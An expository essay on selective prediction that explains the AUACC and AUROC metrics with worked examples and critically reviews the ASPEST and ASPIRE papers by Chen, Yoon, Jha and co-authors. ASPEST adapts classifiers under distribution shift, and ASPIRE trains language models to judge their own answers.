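# Somesh Jha's work on selective prediction: ASPEST and ASPIRE

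## What selective prediction is and how it is measured

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only the inputs on which it seems reliable and abstains on the rest, usually so that a person can deal with them. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the trivia question "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?" OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, answers "Vitamin C". The right answer is vitamin K, and a user who trusted the model could end up taking the wrong vitamin. A selective prediction system can reduce this risk by giving each answer a score that is low when the answer is doubtful. In *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs* (Chen and Yoon, 2024), which uses the same example, the score is 0.1, and the user sees "I don't know!" as a warning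 to look elsewhere. The score doesn't improve the model's answers, but it helps the user tell which ones need checking.

### The rule and the score

A selective predictor has two parts. The predictor f turns an input x into an answer f(x), and the selection score g(x) is a number that decides whether to accept that answer, with higher meaning more trusted. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold τ, and the rule is then:

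- if g(x) ≥ τ, output f(x);
- if g(x) < τ, abstain.

Raising τ means fewer answers and, with luck, better ones. Luck comes into it because nothing in the rule itself makes g informative.

Selective prediction is much older than language models. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, studied a classifier that looks at the k labelled examples nearest to a new observation and declines to decide if fewer than k′ of them belong to the same class. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, a three-to-two split produces no decision. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to this paper and to one by Chow from the same year. They distinguish abstaining because the model cannot tell the classes apart in some region from abstaining because the input is too unlike the training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On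 the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the reject option, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks.

The usual score is still the one Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred, the largest softmax output. The softmax is the last layer of a neural classifier, and it produces one positive number per class, with the numbers summing to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest number, and g(x) is that number, so the score takes no extra computation. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the classes, it would also be the best possible score for minimizing errors, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) recall in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*.

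In practice they are not the true probabilities. Networks are often overconfident, meaning they assign high scores to wrong answers. This harms selective prediction when wrong answers score higher than right ones. If the overconfidence were uniform across inputs, raising τ would correct for it. Cattelan and Silva tested a strong classifier called EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. With the softmax score, its error rate never drops below 5%, however many photographs it declines, and at low coverage the error rises as the threshold gets stricter. They then computed a different score from the same network's outputs, without retraining it, and got 2% error while answering 55.3% of the photographs. The outputs therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which the softmax score captured poorly. Rabanser and Papernot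 (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the general point that adjustments that only rescale the scores rarely change their order, and so rarely help.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, makes all this worse. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of satellite images, which change from year to year with weather, light and climate. Under shift, accuracy falls and confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness, so the model makes more errors and the rule may let many of them through. The softmax also has to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes the model was trained on, even when an input is unlike any of them. Confidence is also harder to measure for language models, because an answer is a string of word fragments, each with its own probability, and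 the model doesn't produce a single confidence number for the whole string.

### Ten questions

At a given threshold, a selective predictor's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

Take a model that answers ten questions, seven of them correctly, and sort the answers from the highest selection score to the lowest. Suppose the three wrong answers land in fourth, seventh and tenth place. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives this:

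| Answers accepted | Newest answer is | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 83.3% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 71.4% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 77.8% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

To make methods easier to compare, researchers usually summarize the table in one number. AUACC is the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, over all thresholds. In the ASPEST paper, Chen and colleagues set accuracy to 1 at zero coverage and join neighbouring points with straight lines. The same method gives an AUACC of 0.848 for this table.

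AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher selection score than a random wrong one. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 such pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place has three correct answers above it, the one in seventh has five, and the one in tenth has all seven. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the proper order, and the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714. An uninformative score has an average AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

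### What counts as a good AUACC

Unlike AUROC, AUACC has a scale that varies between models, because it depends on the model's overall accuracy, a. Two reference points help in interpreting it.

Suppose first that the score is random. The accepted answers are then a random sample of all the answers, so on average a fraction a of them is correct at every coverage. The curve is flat at height a, and the area under it is about a.

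Now suppose that the ranking is perfect, with every right answer above every wrong one. Until coverage reaches a, the model accepts only right answers, and selective accuracy is 1. Beyond that point the right answers have run out. At coverage c the accepted set still holds a fraction a of all inputs answered correctly, so selective accuracy is a/c. The area is

a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a − a ln a = a(1 − ln a).

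Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derived the same result in terms of the error rate r = 1 − a. Their area under the error curve is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is one minus the expression above. They also show an actual curve for a network that misclassifies about 29% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. When the network answers only the half on which it is most confident, its error rate falls to about 6%.

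For the ten questions, a is 0.7, so the reference points are 0.70 and 0.950. Setting accuracy to 1 at zero coverage raises the random figure slightly, to 0.715, because there are so few questions. The score in the table, at 0.848, is somewhat more than halfway between the reference points. No real score may be able to reach the upper one. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, some inputs are inherently ambiguous, and for these no score computed from the input can predict with certainty which answers will be wrong.

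AUACC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its score ranks the answers. A model with 90% accuracy and a random score gets about 0.90, while a model with 50% accuracy and a perfect ranking gets 0.847. The first model has the higher AUACC, although its score is useless for deciding which answers a person should check. So when a new method raises AUACC, the improvement may come from better answers or better ranking. AUROC measures only the ranking, regardless of the model's accuracy, which is a good reason to report both.

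AUROC and AUACC can disagree even when accuracy is fixed. If the three wrong answers move to second, ninth and tenth place, the number of correctly ordered pairs is still 15, so AUROC stays at 0.714. But AUACC drops from 0.848 to 0.791, because an error near the top lowers the accuracy of small accepted sets. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weighting of high-confidence errors excessive and propose a different area for that reason. I find it hard to call either ranking better in general, because the choice depends on how many questions need answers. Someone who wants answers to 80% of them gets 87.5% accuracy from the second ranking and 75% from the first.

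### No threshold and no guarantee

AUACC and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, not their actual values, so doubling every score changes neither area. That suits a researcher comparing methods, but a deployer has to fix one τ before the questions arrive, as Traub and colleagues stress. Neither area is enough to choose that τ or predict the resulting error rate.

Choosing a threshold from a table like the one above is risky. The top three answers were all right, but an error rate of zero on three answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 63%. Even that bound holds only if someone fixed the threshold before looking at the results.

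Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper gives a separate procedure for this problem. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, a target error rate, a tolerated probability of failure and a set of labelled examples. The procedure runs a binary search over thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate, adjusted for having tried several thresholds. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and is easier than CIFAR-100, they asked for at most 1% error with 99.9% probability. The classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, they could guarantee 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

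The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will later receive, so it fails under distribution shift. ASPEST and ASPIRE, developed by Somesh Jha and his co-authors, improve the model and its score but leave the choice of threshold to the deployer. The ASPEST paper also reports the largest coverage at which a method reaches a target accuracy, which is more practical than the area under the curve. But this figure is calculated with the best threshold for the test data, and finding that threshold requires true labels that a deployer does not have.

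### The people and the two papers

Both papers have the same six authors: Jiefeng Chen, Jinsung Yoon, Sayna Ebrahimi, Sercan Arik, Tomas Pfister and Somesh Jha. Jha is a professor of computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and both papers also list him under Google. Chen was a doctoral student at Wisconsin and did the work during an internship at Google, where the other four worked. Jha and Yingyu Liang supervised Chen's dissertation, *Robust Deep Learning Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which has a chapter on each method.

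ASPEST, which uses a few human labels to adapt a classifier to changed data, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2024. ASPIRE, which trains a language model to judge its own answers, appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2023, a companion volume to a large language processing conference. Chen and Yoon described ASPIRE on Google's research blog on 18 January 2024.

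The ASPEST paper aims to direct human review to the inputs that need it. In its ideal case, a model is right on 80% of its inputs, and the selection score sends exactly the other 20% to a person. If the reviewer instead received a random 20%, they would see only a fifth of the errors, and 16% of all the answers would still be wrong.

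## ASPEST: using a few human labels when the data change

A selection score can only choose among the answers a model gives, and after a distribution shift, few of those may be right. Chen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.4% of new MNIST digits correctly. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs from Google Street View, its accuracy was 24.68%. If a user wants 90% of the accepted answers to be right, even a perfect ranking could accept only 27.4% of the photographs (24.68/0.9). Ranking by the softmax score allowed only 0.08% to be accepted, so people would have had to read nearly all 26,032 photographs themselves.

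ASPEST, short for Active Selective Prediction using Ensembles and Self-Training, uses some of that human effort earlier. The user has a trained classifier, its training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from a changed distribution. People label M of these inputs, where M is the labelling budget. The algorithm uses the labels to improve both the classifier and its selection score, and the usual threshold rule then determines which remaining inputs go to a person. Chen and colleagues call this problem active selective prediction. "Active" refers to active learning, which means choosing which unlabelled examples people should label so that a few labels improve the model as much as possible.

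### Which examples to label

Most active learning methods look for uncertain examples, for varied ones, or for some mixture. Margin sampling picks the inputs for which the two largest class probabilities are closest together. k-Center-Greedy picks inputs that are spread out over the data, and BADGE combines the two aims. Chen and colleagues gave each method 100 labels on SVHN, and paired the three older ones with a single network and the softmax score:

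| Method | Accuracy | Overconfidence ratio | AUACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | 58.10% | 13.18% | 76.79% |
| BADGE | 56.55% | 8.37% | 76.06% |
| k-Center-Greedy | 32.68% | 0.04% | 48.83% |
| ASPEST | 71.82% | 0.10% | 88.84% |

The overconfidence ratio measures how often the network misclassifies a photograph with a confidence of 1, the maximum. (The definition is unclear about whether this is a share of all the unlabelled photographs or only of the misclassified ones, but margin sampling does far worse than ASPEST either way.) These errors are the worst kind for a selective predictor, because no threshold can remove them without removing every other answer too. With margin sampling, no threshold gave 90% accuracy, presumably because the answers with a confidence of 1 were already less accurate than that. Margin sampling uses its labels on inputs near the boundary between two classes,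 so those labels do little to correct confident errors far from it.

k-Center-Greedy avoids the confident errors, but its labels barely improve the classifier. Its ranking isn't good either. On the scale from a random score to a perfect one, which depends on a model's accuracy, its AUACC lies about 44% of the way up. Margin sampling gets to 59% and ASPEST to 72%, so ASPEST improves both the answers and their order.

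*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes similar failures under another kind of shift, a change in the mix of subgroups. In that setting, uncertainty sampling fails when the training data contain spurious correlations, and diversity sampling can waste labels on outliers.

### The algorithm

ASPEST keeps margin sampling, for the sake of accuracy, and tries to cure the overconfidence by other means. It works as follows, with the default settings:

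1. Make five copies of the classifier and train each for another 1,000 steps on the original data, in a different random order. Every 200 steps, record the copy's softmax outputs on the whole test batch. The average of all these outputs is the checkpoint ensemble, a checkpoint being a model as it stands at one point of its training.
2. Find the M/10 unlabelled inputs with the smallest margin, meaning the largest averaged probability minus the second largest. People label them.
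3. Throw away the old average. Train each copy on all the human labels so far together with the original data, and build a new average from checkpoints taken every five epochs (passes through the labelled examples).
4. Collect the test inputs on which the average has a confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1, and draw a random sample of them, no larger than a tenth of the batch. Train each copy on these inputs with the averaged probabilities as targets, again alongside the original data. Add the new checkpoints to the average.
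5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

At the end, the class with the highest averaged probability is the answer f(x), and that probability is the selection score g(x).

Averaging the checkpoints' predictions helps because training on a few labels makes a network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Earlier checkpoints are less confident, so including them lowers the confidence score of many errors.

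Step 4 is self-training, and its targets are pseudo-labels, a model's own predictions on unlabelled examples. Ordinary pseudo-labels would make overconfidence worse. Say the average gives a photograph a probability of 0.92 for "3" and 0.08 for "8", and let q be the probability that one of the copies gives to "3". If the pseudo-label is simply "3", the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln q. It falls from 0.083 at q = 0.92 to 0.001 at q = 0.999, so training pushes q towards 1 even if the photograph shows an 8. ASPEST keeps both probabilities as a soft label and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

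Σₖ yₖ ln(yₖ / fₖ),

where yₖ is the averaged probability of class k and fₖ the copy's own. This loss is 0 at q = 0.92 and 0.275 at q = 0.999, so it pulls q back towards 0.92.

The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. In a test with one round and 100 labels, self-training raised AUROC from 73.92% to 74.31% on SVHN and from 67.44% to 67.92% on Amazon reviews. Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant, but both gains are small, at less than half a percentage point.

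The number of labelling rounds matters a great deal. With 100 labels on SVHN, the ensemble's accuracy was about 25% after the first ten labels and reached 71% only after all ten rounds. When people supplied all 100 labels at once, ASPEST's AUACC was only 62.53%, below the 69.85% of a plain ensemble with margin sampling. On the shift from photographs to clip art, ASPEST was ahead even with one round. Anyone who wants the published gains will probably need labellers who can come back ten times and wait for retraining between rounds. With 500 labels, a full run took between 18 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes on A100 graphics processors, depending on the dataset.

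### A forerunner from 2021

Some of these techniques come from a paper Jha co-wrote, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). It addresses a related task, estimating a classifier's accuracy on changed data and finding its errors without any human labels for those data. The algorithm trains an ensemble and flags each input on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the classifier's answer. It then trains a new ensemble with the majority votes as pseudo-labels for the flagged inputs, and repeats this several times to find more errors. In one version, the ensemble consists of checkpoints from a single training run. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, this version's accuracy estimates were off by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 for the best earlier method.

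The 2021 algorithm uses pseudo-labels differently. They push the new ensemble away from the classifier's answers on suspected errors, whereas ASPEST's pull the five copies towards their own average on inputs they probably get right. A theorem also shows that the 2021 algorithm finds most of the errors if its ensembles rarely err where the classifier is right, mostly disagree with it on the errors already flagged, and are either right or divided on the rest. ASPEST has no such theorem. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people could label the flagged inputs and retrain the classifier on them, which is close to what ASPEST does.

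### How large the gains are

Chen and colleagues compared ASPEST with fourteen baselines. Each baseline combines a way of choosing examples with either a single network or a deep ensemble, which here means five separately trained copies whose final outputs the method averages. With 100 labels on SVHN, ASPEST raised AUACC from the best baseline's 79.36% to 88.84%. The other gains they highlight, all with 500 labels, are smaller:

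- from 68.85% to 71.61% on DomainNet, for a classifier that learned from photographs and met clip art;
- from 76.63% to 77.69% on Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict the star rating from the text and the reviewers are new;
- from 87.89% to 88.28% on Otto, a table of products to sort into nine categories, with unusual products as the test set.

The experiments covered eight distribution shifts with three labeling budgets each, and ASPEST had the highest average AUACC in all 24 settings. The table gives its lead over the best baseline in percentage points. The budgets are 100, 500 and 1,000 labels for SVHN, and 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for the rest.

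| Shift | Accuracy before adaptation | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches | 16.00% | 3.24 | 2.84 | 2.88 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 24.68% | 9.48 | 2.31 | 1.06 |
| Photographs to paintings | 26.29% | 2.07 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Photographs to clip art | 33.37% | 2.76 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| Satellite images, later years | 38.01% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 61.40% | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
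| Otto, unusual products | 66.09% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 71.05% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The largest gain, 9.48 points, also appears in the abstract but is far from typical. The next largest is 3.24 points and the median is 1.06. The 9.48-point gain is over a deep ensemble with photographs picked at random for labeling. With so few labels, this baseline did slightly better than the same ensemble with margin sampling (78.59%).

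Luck probably helped too. Each result is an average of three runs, and ASPEST's AUACC in the same setting is 84.94% with four copies and 84.51% with six. It's hard to see why five copies should score about four points higher than both. Even at 84.5%, the gain would be about five points, still the largest in the table.

A small gain in AUACC can come with a more useful gain in the share of inputs answered at a given accuracy. On the satellite images with 500 labels, ASPEST leads by only 0.53 points in AUACC, but at 70% accuracy it can answer 53.05% of the inputs, compared with 47.39% for the best baseline.

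ASPEST trains on unlabelled test inputs and the fourteen baselines don't, so a fairer comparison is with deep ensembles that add unsupervised domain adaptation. This method also uses those inputs, training a network to represent the old and new data in similar ways. These ensembles beat plain ASPEST in 7 of the 24 settings, but never by more than 0.33 points. With 100 labels on SVHN, the best of them reached 82.14%. Adding domain adaptation to ASPEST often helped a little, but in that SVHN setting it lowered the result by more than four points.

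Chen and colleagues removed the parts of ASPEST one at a time to find out which part matters. With 100 labels on SVHN, the deep ensemble with margin sampling has an AUACC of 78.59%. Adding checkpoints without self-training gives 78.09%, so checkpoints don't help on their own. Self-training without checkpoints gives 83.78%, and the full method gives 88.84%. The checkpoints seem to help by supplying better pseudo-labels, at least when labels are scarce. With 500 labels, they add almost nothing to self-training on SVHN (96.54% without them, 96.62% with them), although they still add 1.67 points on clip art.

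### How much work people save

According to the paper, people need to handle only 5.09% of the SVHN photographs for 90% accuracy. They first label 1,000 of the 26,032 photographs, which is the full labeling budget. ASPEST then answers 98.70% of the remaining 25,032 and defers about 325 to people, who therefore handle about 1,325 in total.

The same calculation gives 10.8% for the best baseline, the deep ensemble with margin sampling, and 27.3% for a single network with 1,000 randomly chosen labels. Without any labels, people would have to handle nearly everything. So most of the reduction in human work comes from labelling a thousand photographs and retraining, whatever the method, and ASPEST then halves the work left by the best baseline.

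A 90% accuracy target is also not very strict. It allows up to a tenth of the accepted answers to be wrong, or about 2,470 photographs that nobody reviews. ASPEST's classifier was already right on 89.2% of the remaining photographs before it deferred any.

The 5.09% figure also depends on using the best threshold for the test data, which a deployer can't find without the true labels. The 1,000 human-labelled examples are unreliable for choosing it because the algorithm picked them for their small margins. To estimate the error rate properly, people would also have to label a separate random sample.

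### Assumptions

ASPEST needs the whole test batch in advance. It takes its final answers and scores from a running average with one row for each input in the batch, and it doesn't keep the checkpoints that produced the average. An input that arrives later therefore has no row, and there are no saved checkpoints to compute one. This is fine for a year's satellite images but awkward for a service that answers requests as they come in. Chen and colleagues leave streaming data to future work.

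The ASPEST paper also assumes that the labellers are always right, and warns that wrong or biased labels could affect both the predictions and the decisions about when to abstain. Labelling errors could matter more for ASPEST than for random labelling, because ASPEST selects inputs that confuse an ensemble, and some of those will be hard for people too.

Chen and colleagues tuned four settings (the number of copies, the number of rounds, the 0.9 cut-off and the weight of the original data) on a single labeled shift, from photographs to infographics, and used the same values for every other dataset. This is fairer than tuning on each test set. But three of the four shifts at the top of the table start from the same photographs and have the same 345 categories as the tuning shift, which may partly explain their larger gains. The severity of the shift may also contribute, since the gains are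 largest where the original classifier does worst. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Was the link between the two fields missing?

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the connection between selective prediction and active learning was missing, which is wrong as a statement about theory. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) proved a close equivalence between the two in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, and they credit the first formal link to a 2012 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

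Some classifiers in a family fit the labelled data about as well as the best one. A cautious selective classifier answers an input only if all of these classifiers agree on it, and an active learner can use the same test to request labels only where they disagree. If the region of disagreement shrinks quickly as labels accumulate, the selective classifier rarely abstains and the active learner rarely needs another label. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv showed that a fast fall in abstentions is equivalent to an exponential reduction in the labels their active learner needs, even when no classifier in the family is perfect.

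Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh's *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (NeurIPS 2021) came closer to ASPEST's practical setting. In their example, a video site sends some uploads to human reviewers. Each review provides a training label, and the model no longer has to classify that video. Their algorithm therefore learns a classifier together with a rule for requesting labels, and counts only the errors on inputs that no person has reviewed. Chen and colleagues also exclude human-labelled inputs from their accuracy figures.

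The ASPEST paper cites neither work. Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim in their introduction, that they are the first to use active learning to improve selective prediction with a focus on distribution shift. The two works don't contradict this claim, because both assume that the data come from one fixed distribution. Publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) doesn't settle whether Chen and colleagues were first, since TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* require convincing evidence for a paper's claims and some interested readers, but don't separately require the work to be the first of its kind.

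### Related and later work

All the results above come from ASPEST's designers, and there seems to be no independent comparison yet. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, also get their selection score from checkpoints, but without changing how the model trains and without new labels. Their paper is the journal version of a 2022 preprint, which came out before ASPEST and is discussed in the ASPEST paper. Their method works for numerical predictions as well as classes, and users can combine it with other selective predictors. It suits someone who has saved a model's checkpoints and can't retrain it.

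Research since ASPEST has mostly addressed related problems. Rabanser and Papernot studied how selective classifiers perform on shifted data without being adapted to it. One test used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew more severe, the classifiers fell further behind a perfect ranking and became confidently wrong. Rabanser and Papernot recommend pairing selective prediction with a more robust ranking or a separate check for shift. ASPEST tries to improve the ranking, but its user has to detect the shift some other way.

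*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews why guarantees are hard to get when the data change. If the test data may differ arbitrarily from the training data, a guarantee requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a classifier that can abstain. The PQ learning framework shows that abstention is enough to make a guarantee possible. In another framework, testable distribution shift, the algorithm may reject the entire test batch. ASPEST cannot do this, so it scores every input even in a batch it cannot handle.

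## ASPIRE: how a language model is trained to judge its own answers

ASPEST starts from a classifier, whose softmax output can serve as a selection score. A language model only computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word), so ASPIRE has to turn these probabilities into a single score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why likelihood is not enough

The likelihood of an answer ŷ to a question x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens already written:

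f(ŷ | x) = ∏ᵢ f(ŷᵢ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁).

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a ten-token answer only 0.35. The usual correction is the normalized likelihood, f_norm = f^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers here. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalizing amounts to assuming that long answers are no more doubtful than short ones. That assumption can fail when the right answer is usually a word or two, as with trivia questions.

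Fine-tuning the model on the task helps but doesn't solve the problem. It makes the reference answers more likely without specifically targeting the mistakes the model tends to make, and Chen and colleagues note that some wrong answers can stay likely enough for the model to give them.

### The scores ASPIRE had to beat

Chen and colleagues compared ASPIRE with five existing scores:

- **Perplexity** is 1/f_norm, with lower values more trusted. It ranks answers exactly as the normalized likelihood does.
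- **Predictive entropy** comes from ten further answers that the model samples for the same question. The score is the average of their log normalized likelihoods.
- **Semantic entropy** also uses ten sampled answers, but groups them by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.
- **Self-eval** adds the words "The answer is" after the proposed answer and compares the model's probabilities for "correct" and "wrong" as the next word.
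- **P(True)** shows the model four sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", then asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True".

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because different wordings of the same answer can make a model look uncertain when it isn't. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. A smaller language model decides which answers to merge by checking whether each implies the other. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions the model must answer from memory, ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

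Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They got encouraging results with models of up to 52 billion parameters, and larger models generally did better. But P(True) failed in the ASPIRE experiments. On CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, P(True) and Self-eval both had an AUROC of about 51% with a fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, where chance is 50%. OPT-30B without fine-tuning did no better. Kadavath and colleagues gave their model up to twenty worked examples of judged answers, while the prompt in the ASPIRE paper has none. The missing examples probably don't explain the failure, though, because Kadavath and colleagues found that examples mainly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, and did less for AUROC.

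Prompted self-evaluation is still erratic on newer models. Phalod (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*. With Qwen-7B on hard science questions, its AUROC was 88.6%, compared with 55.5% for the normalized likelihood. With TinyLlama on questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was 36.3%, worse than random.

The five baselines don't include unnormalized likelihood, and this omission may matter. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared unnormalized likelihood with semantic entropy on four models, using a different measure of ranking quality. On TriviaQA their results matched to two decimal places on every model, and on CoQA they differed by at most 0.02.

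### Three stages of training

ASPIRE trains the model to evaluate its own answers rather than searching for a prompt that gets it to do so. Its main tool is the soft prompt, a short list of trainable vectors added to the model's input while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors have the same form as token vectors but needn't correspond to any words. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the technique as a way to adapt one large model to many tasks by training only a few parameters for each.

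**Task-specific tuning** improves the model's answers. ASPIRE puts a soft prompt θp of 50 vectors in front of the question and trains it on question-answer pairs, 50,000 by default. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the reference answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token.

**Answer sampling.** After θp is trained, the model produces ten answers to every training question by beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most likely ones. A program marks an answer correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.9. Chen and colleagues chose this strict cut-off after checking ten answers to each of 50 questions per dataset by hand. No wrong answer in that sample passed, but the cut-off can reject a right answer if its wording differs from the reference.

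**Self-evaluation learning.** ASPIRE adds another soft prompt of 50 vectors, θs, after the answer, so the model reads θp, the question, the answer and θs in that order. It trains θs to make the next word "correct" after a right answer and "wrong" after a wrong one. For each question, the loss is

L = mean over S_c of [−ln P("correct" | θp, x, ŷ, θs)] + mean over S_w of [−ln P("wrong" | θp, x, ŷ, θs)].

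S_c contains the reference answer and up to two of the most likely sampled answers marked correct. S_w contains up to ten marked wrong, or an empty answer if there were none. If the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 after a right answer, that answer contributes 0.22 to the loss. If it gives "wrong" a probability of only 0.1 after a wrong answer, that answer contributes 2.30, so confident misjudgements influence training most.

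During this last stage, θp is frozen. The model generates its answer before θs is used, so training θs can't change the answer. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and any rise in AUACC from this stage must come from better ranking.

When the system is in use, the self-evaluation score is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "wrong". A score of 0.7 can't safely be read as a 70% chance of being right, because the loss gives right and wrong answers equal total weight for every question, even if the model is right nine times out of ten. This matters less for ranking answers than for showing the score to users.

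The loss also treats each answer separately, although selective prediction depends on how the answers rank by confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues train for this ranking directly in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). Their model states a confidence with each answer, and training ranks the answers in a batch by that confidence. Right answers earn a reward and wrong ones a penalty, and both are larger for more confident answers. In a batch of five, the most confident answer counts for 2.28 and the least confident for 0.2. Unlike ASPIRE's last stage, this method trains the answers and the confidence together.

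### Combining likelihood and self-evaluation

ASPIRE's selection score uses both the normalized likelihood and the self-evaluation score:

g(x) = (1 − α) ln f_norm(ŷ | x) + α ln P(correct), with α = 0.25.

For example, an answer with a normalized likelihood of 0.6 and a self-evaluation score of 0.9 has a selection score of 0.75 ln 0.6 + 0.25 ln 0.9 = −0.41. A second answer, with a likelihood of 0.8 and a self-evaluation score of 0.2, has a selection score of 0.75 ln 0.8 + 0.25 ln 0.2 = −0.57. ASPIRE therefore ranks the first answer higher, despite its lower likelihood. Likelihood still has three times the weight of self-evaluation, and the second answer would have ranked higher with any self-evaluation score above 0.38.

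Chen and colleagues give examples from TriviaQA. Asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the model wrongly answered "Scarface". It correctly named Elton John as the most successful British solo artist in the USA. Semantic entropy ranked "Scarface" above "Elton John", while ASPIRE ranked "Elton John" higher, with a score of −0.82 against −1.05 for "Scarface". Chen and colleagues chose these examples to show ASPIRE's advantages, so the examples illustrate the score but don't show how often it helps.

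The tests of α are better evidence. This table gives the AUROC for OPT-2.7B with θp. SQuAD, like CoQA, has questions about a given passage.

| α | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | 74.23% | 81.74% | 75.72% |
| 0.25 | 80.25% | 84.44% | 82.60% |
| 0.5 | 80.18% | 84.33% | 82.16% |
| 0.75 | 78.37% | 81.52% | 80.98% |
| 1 (self-evaluation only) | 76.08% | 76.39% | 79.48% |

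The learned self-evaluation is far better than the prompted kind, but it usually isn't a good replacement for likelihood. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on six models and three datasets, and self-evaluation alone had a higher AUROC than likelihood alone in only 4 of the 18 cases. Three of those four used the two largest OPT models tested, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B. Combining the two scores with α = 0.25 gave a higher AUROC than either score alone in all 18 cases, so the two must go wrong on partly different answers.

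The exact value of α seems less important. Chen and colleagues chose 0.25 from the five values in the table by testing a single model on validation questions from TriviaQA, and it worked well for the other models and datasets. A value of 0.5 is nearly as good for OPT-2.7B and gives a slightly higher AUROC for some of the smaller models.

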